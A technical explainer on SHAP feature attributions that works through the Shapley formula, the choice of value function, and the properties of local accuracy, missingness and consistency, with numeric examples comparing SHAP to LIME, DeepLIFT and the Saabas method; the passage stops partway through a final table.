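# The axioms of SHAP (local accuracy, missingness, consistency) and the limits of exact computation with continuous features

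## What SHAP computes

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains a single prediction of a machine learning model. It gives each input feature a number, which may be negative, and the numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for that input and a reference output. If a bank uses a model to decide how much to lend, SHAP gives one number each for the applicant's income, existing debts, number of children and so on, all in the currency of the loan. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applying a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work. Their paper had more than 29,000 citations on Google Scholar by late 2025, according to *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025).

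### The amount to divide

Let f be the model, x the input whose prediction we want to explain, and M the number of features. The output f(x) is a single number, such as a price or the probability of one class. SHAP gives each feature i a score φ_i, called its attribution, for that prediction.

For a linear model, f(x) = β_0 + β_1x_1 + … + β_Mx_M, using the term β_ix_i as the score for feature i implicitly compares x_i with zero. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* with a linear model that takes a person's height, weight and gender as inputs. If the data code male as 0, a man's gender scores 0. If they code male as 1, it scores −10, although the model and the man are the same. So a score needs an explicit starting point. In SHAP this is the base value, which represents the output when none of the features are known,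 and the attributions φ_1, …, φ_M sum to f(x) minus the base value.

A deep network or a large ensemble of decision trees has no single coefficient per feature. SHAP therefore compares the model's outputs when some features are present and others are missing. The simplified input is a vector z' of M zeros and ones, with a 1 for each feature that is present. A mapping h_x, specific to the input x, converts z' back into an input the model can process. Van Batenburg illustrates this with a black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels, cut into quarters. The vector (1, 1, 1, 1) maps to the original image, and (0, 1, 1, 0) maps to a copy with the top right and bottom left quarters intact and the other two black. Here M is 4 because SHAP assigns attributions to the quarters rather than to the 65,536 individual pixels.

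The explanation is itself a small model, which takes simplified inputs:

g(z') = φ_0 + φ_1z'_1 + φ_2z'_2 + … + φ_Mz'_M

The constant φ_0 is the base value, and each feature that is present adds its attribution. Lundberg and Lee call any method of this form an additive feature attribution method. They showed that six earlier methods have this form, including LIME, which fits a simple model to the behaviour of f near x, and DeepLIFT, which scores the inputs of a neural network against a reference input. The form alone does not determine the attributions, because many choices of φ_1, …, φ_M have the right total.

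### The Shapley formula

Chen and colleagues explain the rule that picks out one choice using the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up that day. Any set S of employees is a coalition, and v(S) is the profit when exactly those people come to work. When employee i joins them, the profit changes by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), which is i's marginal contribution to S. Sharing out the profit is hard because this contribution depends on who else is there; for example, a salesperson adds little when nobody is making anything to sell.

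The Shapley value of i is a weighted average of i's marginal contributions to all the coalitions that i could join:

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S without i, including the empty one; |S| is the number of members of S, and M! is the product 1 × 2 × … × M. (The 2017 paper prints this weight correctly in one equation and with a slip in another.)

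The weights look arbitrary until one thinks of the players as entering a room one at a time. Suppose that all M! orders of entry are equally likely, and that each player gets credit for the change in v at the moment of entry. Player i finds exactly the coalition S in the room if the members of S came earlier, in any of |S|! orders, and everyone else comes later, in any of (M − |S| − 1)! orders. Divide the product of these two counts by M! and the result is the probability of that event, which is the weight in the formula. With three players the empty coalition has weight 1/3, each of the two one-member coalitions 1/6, and the pair 1/3. The same attribution therefore has a second form,

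φ_i = (1/M!) Σ [ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ]

where the sum now runs over all orders of the players and P is the set of players who come before i in the order at hand.

In SHAP, the players are the features of x, and the model's output replaces the company's profit. The function v, called the value function, must define the model's output when only the features in S are known. The base value φ_0 is v(∅), the value of the empty coalition.

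Lundberg and Lee applied this to a toy sickness score with two features. The score is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. If a missing symptom counts as absent, the base value is 0, so the two attributions for a patient with both symptoms must sum to 2. Adding the fever first raises the score from 0 to 5, and adding the cough then lowers it to 2, so the fever contributes 5 and the cough −3. In the other order, the contributions are swapped. Each symptom's attribution is the average, (5 − 3)/2 = 1. The subset form gives the same answer. The fever can be added to the empty coalition or to the one containing only the cough, each with weight 1/2, so its attribution is ½(5 − 0) + ½(2 − 5) = 1.

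The explanation model for this patient is g(z') = z'_1 + z'_2. It matches the sickness score when both symptoms are present and when both are absent, but for a fever alone it gives 1 where the score is 5. A model with one number per symptom cannot reproduce an interaction between the symptoms, so the formula can only divide the interaction's effect between them. Lundberg and Lee also asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to assign the credit. Across this case and a second one about prize money, they found that people's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. The sickness question is a weak test because only 30 people answered it and its two symptoms are interchangeable.

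SHAP averages over many coalitions because deleting each feature in turn from the full input and recording the drop can give misleading attributions. For the sickness score, this shortcut gives each symptom 2 − 5 = −3, a total of −6, although the score is 2 above its base. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, give a simpler example, the logical expression "1 OR 1". If either input is hidden, the result is still 1, so the shortcut gives both inputs zero. Štrumbelj and Kononenko instead average the output over all values that the hidden inputs could take, treating these as equally likely. The average is 3/4 with both inputs hidden and 1 with at least one known. The first input revealed therefore adds 1/4 and the second adds nothing, so each input gets 1/8 when averaged over the two orders.

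### What it means for a feature to be missing

Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so when only the features in a set S are known, the others must be filled in. There are several ways to do this. Let R be the set of features outside S, x_S the known values, and X a random input from the data distribution.

Conditional SHAP averages the output over the missing features as they are distributed among inputs that share the known values:

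v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Marginal SHAP, which many authors call interventional SHAP, draws the missing features from their distribution in the whole population, whatever the known values are:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

Baseline SHAP takes them from one fixed reference input b:

v(S) = f(x_S, b_R)

The base value is the average prediction E[f(X)] in conditional and marginal SHAP, and the prediction f(b) for the reference input b in baseline SHAP. Conditional and marginal SHAP are equal when the features are statistically independent, because knowing some features then gives no information about the others (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025, *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*). *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes marginal SHAP as the average of baseline SHAP over reference inputs drawn at random from the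 data, and therefore calls it Random Baseline Shapley.

The sickness score can show how much the three differ. In a hypothetical clinic, half the patients have neither symptom, a quarter have only a fever, a quarter have both, and none have only a cough. The value functions and attributions below are for a patient with both symptoms. Baseline SHAP uses a symptom-free patient as the reference.

| Version | v(nothing known) | v(fever known) | v(cough known) | v(both known) | Fever gets | Cough gets |
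|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Marginal | 1.75 | 4.25 | 3.5 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Conditional | 1.75 | 3.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.875 | −0.625 |

The last two rows differ most in the column for a known cough. Everyone who coughs in this clinic also has a fever, so the conditional average is the score for both symptoms, 2. Marginal SHAP keeps the cough but draws the fever from all patients, half of whom have one. It averages 2 with 5, the score for a cough alone, which no patient in the clinic has. In every row, the attributions add up to 2 minus the base value. All three rows apply the Shapley formula exactly to the same model and the same patient, yet the cough raises the score in the first row and lowers it in the other two.

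The name "SHAP" can refer to conditional, marginal or baseline values. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values through the conditional expectation. To make these easier to compute, they assume independent features, which turns the formula into the marginal one. If they also assume a linear model, they can replace each missing feature with its average value, which gives baseline SHAP with the mean as reference. Marzouk and colleagues observe that KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP, two of the most popular algorithms, typically compute marginal values. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls the marginal value function the most common one, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as the standard. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, says the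 value function is often the most consequential modelling choice.

### Where the method came from

The formula is much older than its use on models. In *A value for n-person games* (1953), the game theorist Lloyd Shapley asked what the prospect of playing a game is worth to a player, and derived a unique answer from three axioms. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) lists them as symmetry, efficiency (the shares add up to the whole) and additivity (a player's share in the sum of two games is the sum of that player's shares in each). It also gives the random-order interpretation and applies the formula to landlords and peasants who divide a harvest. Peyton Young later derived the same formula from different axioms, first in a working paper, *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity* (1982), and then in *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games*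 (1985). Young kept symmetry and efficiency but replaced additivity with a monotonicity condition, which requires that a player's share not fall if the game changes so that the player's contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the formula to individual predictions. In 2009, they retrained the classifier on every subset of the features and compared the resulting predictions. In 2010, they instead kept one trained classifier, averaged over the missing features, and proved that the resulting scores are Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, connected such scores with LIME and DeepLIFT under the name "expectation Shapley values" and justified them by Young's conditions of efficiency, symmetry and monotonicity. In 2017, they renamed the scores SHAP values and restated the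 justification for additive explanation models. The 2017 theorem requires local accuracy, missingness and consistency, and no longer lists symmetry as a condition.

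## What local accuracy and missingness require

Local accuracy requires the explanation model g to reproduce the one prediction that it explains. Let x' be the simplified input that corresponds to x, so that h_x(x') = x. The condition of Lundberg and Lee is then

f(x) = g(x') = φ_0 + φ_1x'_1 + φ_2x'_2 + … + φ_Mx'_M

When every feature is present, each x'_i is 1, and the attributions plus φ_0 must add up to exactly f(x). This requirement applies only at x', so g can be arbitrarily far from f once a single feature is removed.

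The equation as printed does not specify φ_0, so setting φ_0 = f(x) and every attribution to zero would satisfy it without explaining the prediction. Van Batenburg prevents this by including φ_0 = v(∅) in the definition. Lundberg and Lee intend the same value but introduce it later, with the regression they use to estimate SHAP values.

### Efficiency under another name

With φ_0 fixed in this way, local accuracy is the efficiency axiom of game theory. Game theorists usually assume v(∅) = 0, so efficiency means that the players' shares add up to the value of the full coalition. In SHAP, v(∅) is the base value and is rarely zero. Subtracting it from every v(S) gives a game that meets this assumption, in which the full coalition has value v(all features) − v(∅).

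In conditional, marginal and baseline SHAP, the full coalition has no missing features to fill in, so its value is f(x). Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) note in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* that Shapley values add up to v(all features) − v(∅) for any v, but to f(x) minus the base value only if v is defined so that v(all features) = f(x) and v(∅) is the base value. Merrick and Taly (2019) conclude in *The Explanation Game* that the full coalition's value is fixed in advance, so the designer of a SHAP variant can choose values only for coalitions with missing features.

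Local accuracy has several other names. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists it as efficiency or completeness. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, call it additivity, which is unfortunate because Shapley's additivity axiom is a different property that concerns the sum of two games.

### How little the sum settles

Local accuracy is one equation in M unknowns, so any M − 1 of the attributions can take any values as long as the last one makes up the difference. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) gives this as the reason further properties are necessary. For the patient with a fever and a cough, whose sickness score is 2 above a base of 0, attributions of 1 and 1 satisfy the equation, but so do 5 and −3, or 1,000 and −998.

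The Saabas method, a heuristic for decision trees, shows the same latitude in practice. It follows the input down the tree and credits the feature at each split with the resulting change in the average output. These changes always add up to the difference between the tree's output for that input and its average output. For example, a tree might output 1 if A and B are both true and 0 otherwise, where A and B are independent and each is true half the time. For an input with both true, if the tree splits on A first, the average output goes from 1/4 to 1/2 to 1, so A gets 1/4 and B gets 1/2. Splitting on B first computes the same function but swaps the two scores. Lundberg and colleagues criticise the method for this dependence on a feature's position in the tree, but local accuracy does not rule it out, because the scores total 3/4 either way.

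### What the total is measured from

SHAP values sum to the difference between the model's output and the base value, so changing the base value changes what they explain. Chen, Lundberg and Lee show this with a neural network that uses US health survey data to predict death within fifteen years. They explain its output for a 74-year-old man by comparing him with two groups. His age and sex dominate the explanation when he is compared with the general population. When he is compared with other older men, the effect of sex disappears, age counts for less, and physical activity counts for much more.

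In an example from Merrick and Taly, a moving company's model outputs 1 for men who are good lifters and 0 for everyone else. Among the applicants, 50% are men who lift well, 40% are men who do not, and 10% are women who do not. For a man who lifts well, marginal SHAP starts from a base value of 0.5, the average output, and gives 0.05 to sex and 0.45 to lifting. If all four combinations of sex and lifting count as equally likely, the base value is 0.25 and each feature gets 0.375. Both results are locally accurate because the base value and attributions add up to the model's output of 1. It therefore makes little sense to compare raw attributions from two tools without checking that their base values agree.

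### Why LIME can fail and DeepLIFT does not

LIME also produces a model of the form g, but it finds the coefficients by fitting a linear model to many perturbed copies of the input. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (Pelegrina, Duarte and Grabisch, 2022) describes the usual procedure for tabular data. A copy in which k features count as missing gets the weight exp(−k/α²), where α² is 0.75M by default, and the fit includes a penalty on large coefficients. The original input has the largest weight, 1, but it is only one of many points, so least squares will miss it if that brings the fit closer to the others.

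The sickness score makes the miss visible. Suppose that LIME uses each of the four combinations of symptoms once, with the default α and no penalty. The weights are 1 for both symptoms, about 0.51 for each symptom alone, and about 0.26 for neither. The best fit is then

g(z') = 3.493 − 0.286z'_1 − 0.286z'_2

For the patient with both symptoms, g gives 2.92 where the model gives 2. Lundberg and Lee blame such failures on LIME's heuristic choice of weights, loss and penalty. Their remedy, Kernel SHAP, keeps the regression but puts infinite weight on the full and empty coalitions. This forces g to equal 2 for the full coalition and 0 for the empty one, and the fit returns the Shapley values, 1 for each symptom.

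An unpenalised LIME fit would satisfy local accuracy if the effects of the two symptoms simply added up, because a line would then fit all four points exactly. But the version for tables has a second source of error that better weights would not fix. It sorts each feature's values into bins and records only whether a perturbed copy falls into the same bin as x. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out the resulting coefficients when f is linear. These add up to g(x'), which is a weighted average of f over all the points that share x's bins and so generally differs from f(x). They prove that the error at x stays bounded away from zero in general. Concentrating the weights more tightly around x does not help, because the copies that still count would all share x's bins, and the fit would be a constant.

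*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) shows that a linear surrogate of a curved model has a positive error over any neighbourhood of x, however small. The surrogate can still be locally accurate, because local accuracy only requires it to equal f(x) at x. A tangent line at x, for example, meets this requirement despite its error over the neighbourhood.

DeepLIFT gets the sum right by construction. It compares the input x with a reference input r and gives each feature a contribution C_i, subject to a rule called summation-to-delta:

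C_1 + C_2 + … + C_M = f(x) − f(r)

With φ_i = C_i and φ_0 = f(r), this is local accuracy. To see how a network can keep to the rule, write the sickness score as

f(x) = 5(x_1 + x_2) − 8 max(0, x_1 + x_2 − 1)

The max is a standard network unit that passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Between the symptom-free reference and the patient with both symptoms, its input rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1. DeepLIFT's rescale rule divides the change in output by the change in input and uses the result, 1/2, as the unit's slope. Each symptom then gets 5 − 8 × 1/2 = 1, for a total of 2. With the unit's ordinary slope at the patient's values, which is 1, each symptom would get −3, for a total of −6.

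DeepLIFT divides the whole change in each unit's output among that unit's inputs, so the contributions of the input features sum to the change in the model's output. Chen, Lundberg and Lee prove this layer by layer. They extend the proof to chains in which one model's output feeds another, provided that the contributions computed for each model sum to the change in that model's output. DeepLIFT's contributions equal the Shapley values here, but a correct sum does not guarantee that they will.

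Lundberg and colleagues score how closely a method meets local accuracy. Over 100 predictions, they take the root-mean-square gap between the model's output and the sum of the attributions, divide it by the root-mean-square output, and convert the ratio into a score. A ratio below one in a million gets the full score of 1. The LIME fit above is off by 0.92 on an output of 2, a ratio of 0.46, which would give a score of 0.2.

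### Missingness, and why it is usually empty

The second property is

x'_i = 0 ⟹ φ_i = 0

Missingness requires that a feature absent from the original input get no attribution. Local accuracy alone does not ensure this. Lundberg and Lee's equation multiplies φ_i by x'_i, which is 0 for an absent feature, so φ_i could take any value without changing the sum.

Missingness has a practical effect when the input is text. In a bag-of-words model, the input is a count for each word in a vocabulary, and x'_i is 1 if word i occurs in the message. A short message contains few of the words, and missingness sets the scores of all the others to zero. Van Batenburg also mentions the case of a failed measurement that left no usable value.

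Missingness places no constraint on the attributions for a complete row of a table, because the condition x'_i = 0 never holds. If a loan applicant has filled in every field, x' is a vector of ones. An applicant without children has the value 0 in the column for children, but the value is known, so the feature is present and its x'_i is 1. The same is true of a photograph divided into quarters when all four are present. Lundberg and Lee remark that all the earlier methods they discuss satisfy missingness, but any method would satisfy it on complete inputs like these.

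Lundberg and Lee include missingness in the theorem because they need it to carry results about games over to explanations. All players in a game take part, but some of an explanation's M places may belong to features that the input lacks. Van Batenburg treats the present features as the players and v(S) − v(∅) as the game, then proves that local accuracy of the explanation is equivalent to efficiency in the game. The proof uses missingness once, to replace the sum over all M places with the sum over the players. If absent features could have nonzero attributions, all M attributions might total f(x) − φ_0 while the players' attributions did not.

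The formula in the 2017 theorem uses the wrong number of players when some features are absent. It sums only over coalitions of present features, but its weights use M, the number of all features. Van Batenburg tests it with M = 3 and the third feature absent, in a game worth 0 with no features, 1 with either present feature and 2 with both. Each present feature should get 1, but the formula gives it 1/2, because the weights on its two marginal contributions are 1/6 and 1/3, which add up to 1/2 instead of 1. Van Batenburg's corrected version is the ordinary Shapley formula with the present features as the only players. It replaces M with the number of present features and corrects the factorials, which the 2017 theorem also misprints. In the example, both weights become 1/2 and each present feature gets 1. For a row with no missing features, the number of present features is M, so the misprinted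 factorials are the only error.

### Two properties with one name

Missingness is easily confused with the null-feature property, which game theorists know as the null-player or dummy axiom:

v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every coalition S without i ⟹ φ_i = 0

Shapley values always satisfy missingness, since a weighted average of zeros is zero. People often expect a different property, that a feature the model never uses should score zero.

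| Property | When φ_i must be 0 | What one has to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Missingness (2017) | x'_i = 0 | The input |
| Null-feature property | Feature i never changes v | The value function |
| Unused features get zero | f never reads feature i | The model |

A black pixel in a photograph illustrates the difference between the first two rows. The pixel is present, so missingness does not apply to it. But if the reference input is an all-black image, replacing the pixel changes nothing, and baseline SHAP must give it zero. Chen, Lundberg and Lee found this effect in an image classifier. The dark pixels of a black object looked important but got little attribution with a black reference, and they got substantial attribution when the references were 1,000 random training images. The third row can also differ from the second, because in conditional SHAP a feature the model does not use can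 change v if it is correlated with one the model does use, as Merrick and Taly point out.

The null-feature property also holds in only one direction. As *Null importance* (2026) stresses, a score of zero does not show that a feature contributed nothing. If the sickness score were 3 for a fever alone, 5 for a cough alone and 2 for both, the fever would add 3 when it came first and subtract 3 when it came second. Its attribution, the average of the two, would be 0.

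Many papers use the name "missingness" for the null-feature property. Lundberg and Lee, who published the original definition in 2017, did so in Lundberg et al. (2019) and Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021). Pelegrina and colleagues and *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) do the same. Other papers still use the original condition, including *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025).

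*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) derives SHAP's missingness from the null-player property. This works for the bag of words, where an absent word has a count of zero whether its entry in z' is 1 or 0, so it can never change v. It does not work in van Batenburg's setting, where different simplified inputs must map to different model inputs, so switching on an absent feature may well change the output.

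For a complete row of a table, whether missingness constrains the attributions depends on which definition is used. Lundberg and colleagues call missingness trivial, which is fair for the 2017 condition but not for the one they print. Suppose the clinic also records headaches, which the sickness score ignores. For a patient with all three symptoms and a symptom-free reference, splitting the score of 2 equally gives each symptom 2/3. This split is locally accurate and satisfies missingness as defined in 2017, but it fails the null-feature property because it gives credit to the headache, which never changes the score.

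## What consistency requires

Local accuracy and missingness can be checked on a single model. Consistency compares two models. If every marginal contribution of feature i is at least as large in the second model as in the first, then i's attribution must not be smaller in the second. Lundberg and Lee state this for two models f and f' at the same input x. With v and v' for the two value functions, the condition is

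v'(S ∪ {i}) − v'(S) ≥ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) for every coalition S without i ⟹ φ_i(f', x) ≥ φ_i(f, x)

The consistency condition applies only when both value functions fill in missing features the same way, so it does not cover a comparison between, for example, baseline SHAP for one model and conditional SHAP for the other.

The earlier sickness score is 5 for a fever or a cough alone and 2 for both. With a symptom-free reference, each symptom gets an attribution of 1 when a patient has both. If a revised model raises the score for both symptoms to 4, a fever still adds 5 on its own, but it lowers the score of a patient with a cough by 1 instead of 3. Neither contribution has fallen, so consistency requires that the fever's attribution not drop below 1. The Shapley formula gives (5 − 1)/2 = 2.

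Now suppose the revised model also lowers the score for a fever alone from 5 to 4. The fever's first contribution has gone down and its second has gone up, so consistency no longer applies. The Shapley value happens to rise to 1.5, but a method that lowered the fever's attribution would not violate consistency.

This makes the condition hard to satisfy. With M features, there are 2^(M−1) coalitions that feature i could join, or 524,288 for 20 features. If the feature's contribution falls in even one of them, consistency places no constraint on its attribution. Two models trained separately on the same data will rarely meet all the inequalities, so the property matters mostly for models that differ in a controlled way, such as when someone has added a term to one of them.

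Shapley values are consistent because each one is a weighted average of a feature's marginal contributions. The weights are positive and depend only on coalition size, so they are the same for both models, and the average cannot fall if none of the marginal contributions do.

### The same condition in game theory

Consistency corresponds to Young's strong monotonicity condition, with features in place of players and models in place of games. Lundberg and Lee describe Young's axioms only as "similar" to theirs. Van Batenburg proves that consistency and strong monotonicity are equivalent when the definition of consistency is limited to features present in x.

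A rule for dividing the proceeds of a game depends only on the values of the coalitions, but an explanation method can use the whole model, so its scores could depend on the layout of a decision tree or the order of the columns in a table. Van Batenburg therefore begins the proof by showing that a consistent method must give the same scores to two models with the same game v(S) − v(∅). This means that each consistent method amounts to a rule for games at any given x, and the two inequalities then translate directly into each other.

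Checking only present features makes a difference for inputs such as short text messages, which lack some features. The 2017 definition checks the inequality for every simplified input, including those that switch on a feature x does not have. Van Batenburg objects that absent features are not supposed to matter, and checks only coalitions of present ones. This leaves fewer inequalities to meet, so more pairs of models qualify and the revised property is more demanding. The two versions are identical for a complete table row, where every feature is present.

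### Equal contributions, equal scores

If feature i has exactly the same marginal contributions in f and f', consistency applies in both directions, giving φ_i(f', x) ≥ φ_i(f, x) and φ_i(f, x) ≥ φ_i(f', x), so the two attributions are equal. Van Batenburg credits this observation to Young. This result is often easier to use than the inequality, because equal contributions are easy to arrange.

Adding a constant to the model leaves feature i's marginal contributions unchanged, because it shifts v(S ∪ {i}) and v(S) by the same amount. In baseline SHAP, adding any function of the other features also leaves them unchanged, because the added term cancels from v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The same holds in marginal SHAP, and in conditional SHAP when the features are independent. In all these cases, consistency requires i's score to stay the same.

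The equality form also rules out the Saabas scores for "A and B", which depend on which feature the tree tests first. A tree that tests A first and a tree that tests B first compute the same function, so with the same data they have the same v, and a consistent method must give them the same scores.

The equality form of consistency requires a null feature to get the same score at a given x in every model in which it is null, because its marginal contributions are all zero in each of those models. Consistency does not require that score to be zero.

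### Two trees for fever and cough

The standard illustration of inconsistency is a pair of small decision trees. Each tree predicts a risk score from two symptoms, and a quarter of the data falls into each of its four leaves. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced this example, and *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) extended it to more measures.

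Model A outputs 80 for a patient with both a fever and a cough, and 0 for everyone else. Model B adds 10 to that output whenever the patient has a cough, so it outputs 90 for both symptoms, 10 for a cough alone and 0 otherwise. The average output is 20 in A and 25 in B. Model A splits on fever first, while Model B splits on cough first because cough is now the more informative symptom.

For a patient with both symptoms, the cough has a marginal contribution in Model A of 20 when it comes first (the average output rises from 20 to 40) and 40 when it comes second (from 40 to 80). In Model B these contributions are both 5 higher, at 25 and 45, so a consistent method must not lower the cough's score. The fever's contributions are 20 and 40 in both models, because the extra term does not involve it, so its score must not change.

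The Saabas method, which Ando Saabas described in a 2014 blog post, fails on both counts. It credits each change in the average output along the patient's path to the feature tested there. In Model A, the average rises from 20 to 40 at the fever test and from 40 to 80 at the cough test, so the fever scores 20 and the cough 40. In Model B, the cough is tested first and scores 50 − 25 = 25, while the fever scores 90 − 50 = 40. The cough's score falls even though the cough has a larger effect on the output in Model B, and the fever's score doubles even though its effect is the same in both models.

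Three common measures of a feature's importance across a whole dataset can be computed for the same trees. Gain is the reduction in error, here mean squared error, from splits on the feature. The split count is the number of times the tree splits on the feature. Permutation importance is the increase in error after shuffling the feature's column. For these figures, shuffling amounts to replacing each value with an independent draw.

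| Measure | Fever in A | Cough in A | Fever in B | Cough in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, patient with both symptoms | 30 | 30 | 30 | 35 |
| Saabas, same patient | 20 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| Gain | 400 | 800 | 800 | 625 |
| Split count | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Permutation | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 2,050 |
| Average size of SHAP values | 20 | 20 | 20 | 25 |

Like the Saabas method, gain and split count lower the cough's importance. This mattered in practice in 2017, when gain was the default importance measure in XGBoost, scikit-learn and the R package gbm, and XGBoost used the Saabas method to explain single predictions.

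The word "inconsistent" applies more loosely to the dataset measures than to the Saabas method. The formal property concerns a feature's signed score for one prediction, while gain and split counts have no sign and don't belong to any particular prediction. The table still shows that these measures can move in the wrong direction even when a feature's effect grows by a constant 10 points.

### Why the Saabas method fails

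Suppose that no feature occurs twice on the path that x takes through the tree. Then the Saabas score of a feature i on that path is a single marginal contribution,

φ_i = v(A_i ∪ {i}) − v(A_i)

where A_i is the set of features that the tree tests before i. This is the term that i would receive in the random-order form of the Shapley formula if the features entered in the order of the path. For an ensemble whose output is a sum of trees, the method adds up the scores from the individual trees.

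An attribution can use a single order and still be consistent. Van Batenburg proves this for a fixed-order attribution, which adds the features in one chosen order and gives each the change it causes. Each feature's score is its marginal contribution to one fixed coalition, so if none of feature i's contributions falls, neither does its score. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg and colleagues argue that Saabas values must violate consistency because they do not average over all the orders and so differ from SHAP values. Their conclusion is right, as the two trees prove, but their argument fails because a fixed-order attribution does not average over all the orders either.

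The Saabas method fails because the order of the features depends on the model. The cough comes second in Model A, where it scores 40, and first in Model B, where it scores 25. If the order were the same in both models, the cough's score would rise by 5, from 20 to 25 if it came first or from 40 to 45 if it came second.

The dependence on position gets worse in deeper trees. Take ten independent features, each true half the time, and a tree that outputs 1 only if all ten are true. For an input with all ten true, the first split moves the average output from 1/1,024 to 1/512, so its feature gets about 0.001 of the credit. The last split moves it from 1/2 to 1, so its feature gets 0.5. SHAP gives each of the ten about 0.1. Lundberg and colleagues find this particularly troubling because tree-growing algorithms choose the most useful splits first, so the features near the root, which get the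 least credit here, are likely to be the most important.

A large ensemble can reduce the problem. Lundberg and colleagues prove that Saabas values equal SHAP values in the limit of infinitely many trees, if the features are binary and each tree is fully grown with its splits chosen at random. Each tree then gives one random order of the features, and all orders occur equally often across the ensemble. Real ensembles are finite, and their trees are usually pruned and grown greedily, so the theorem explains why the method may do better with more trees, but it does not show that the method is safe to use.

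### Two features in one model

Lundberg and colleagues (2018) also use the two trees to argue that, without consistency, one cannot compare the scores of different features, because the feature with the larger score may be the less important one. This happens in Model B, where the Saabas method gives the fever 40 and the cough 25, although the cough contributes more than the fever both when it comes first (25 against 20) and when it comes second (45 against 40).

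But consistency would not have prevented it. The fixed-order attribution that always adds the cough first is consistent, and in Model B it gives the cough 25 and the fever 40, the same scores that were supposed to show what goes wrong without consistency. Consistency relates the cough's score in one model to its score in another. It contains no inequality between φ_cough and φ_fever, so it cannot guarantee their order.

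Shapley values do allow such a comparison, because they treat the two features alike. Subtracting the formula for feature j from the formula for feature i leaves

φ_i − φ_j = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 2)! / (M − 1)! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) ]

where the sum runs over the coalitions S that contain neither i nor j. If adding i always gives at least as high a value as adding j, then φ_i is at least as large as φ_j. In Model B the only such coalition is the empty one, its weight is 1, and the difference is 50 − 45 = 5, which matches the scores of 35 and 30.

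The paper also reports an experiment on how features are ranked within one model. Lundberg and colleagues trained an XGBoost model to score the sentiment of 11,712 tweets about airlines, using the words as features. For each of 2,928 further tweets, they took the feature with the most negative attribution and replaced its value with that from a random training tweet. If the feature had pulled the prediction down, the output should go up. The total increase was largest when SHAP values picked the feature, ahead of the Saabas method and three dataset-wide measures. This is decent evidence that SHAP ranks features better than Saabas does on that task, but it doesn't test consistency, because the model never changes.

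### A steeper slope and a lower score

The same paper's paraphrase of consistency, that a change which gives a feature a larger impact will never decrease its attribution, is false for the two trees if read literally. For a patient with a fever but no cough, the absence of a cough lowers the predicted risk. Cough has a larger impact in Model B than in Model A, but its SHAP value is lower, at −35 instead of −30. This doesn't violate consistency, which allows a score to fall when the feature's marginal contributions fall, and here they fall from −20 and −40 to −25 and −45.

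One might try to repair the paraphrase by ignoring the sign, so that a steeper dependence on a feature gives a score of larger magnitude. Sundararajan and Najmi turn this into an axiom called Strong Monotonicity. If f_2 has at least as large a slope in feature i as f_1 at every point, and neither slope is ever negative, then i's attribution for f_2 must be at least as large in magnitude as for f_1. Young's condition has the same name but is about contributions to v, not the slopes of the model.

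They then show that SHAP can violate it. Let x take the values 1, 2 and 3 with equal probability, and let y, independent of x, take the values 1 and 2 with equal probability. The first model is √x + y and the second is x + y. For x ≥ 1 the slope of √x is at most 1/2, and the slope of x is 1, so the second model is at least twice as steep in x everywhere. The input to explain is x = 2, y = 2. Because x and y are independent, conditional and marginal SHAP agree, and both have these values:

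| Model | v(nothing known) | v(x known) | v(y known) | v(both known) | x gets | y gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| √x + y | 2.882 | 2.914 | 3.382 | 3.414 | 0.032 | 0.5 |
| x + y | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |

The score of x falls from about 0.032 to exactly 0. These are exact Shapley values, so the drop is not due to sampling error.

The formal consistency axiom still holds. In the first model, x contributes √2 − (1 + √2 + √3)/3 ≈ 0.032, whether it comes before or after y. In the second, it contributes 2 − 2 = 0 in either position. Because x contributes less in the second model, consistency allows its attribution to fall but not to rise. The contribution of y is 0.5 in both models and in either position, and its attribution stays the same, as the equality form of the axiom requires.

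The score of x depends on how far the output at x = 2 lies from the average over x, and a steeper slope changes that average along with the output. Marginal SHAP is an average of baseline SHAP over reference inputs, which makes the effect easy to trace:

| Reference value of x | Score of x in √x + y | Score of x in x + y |
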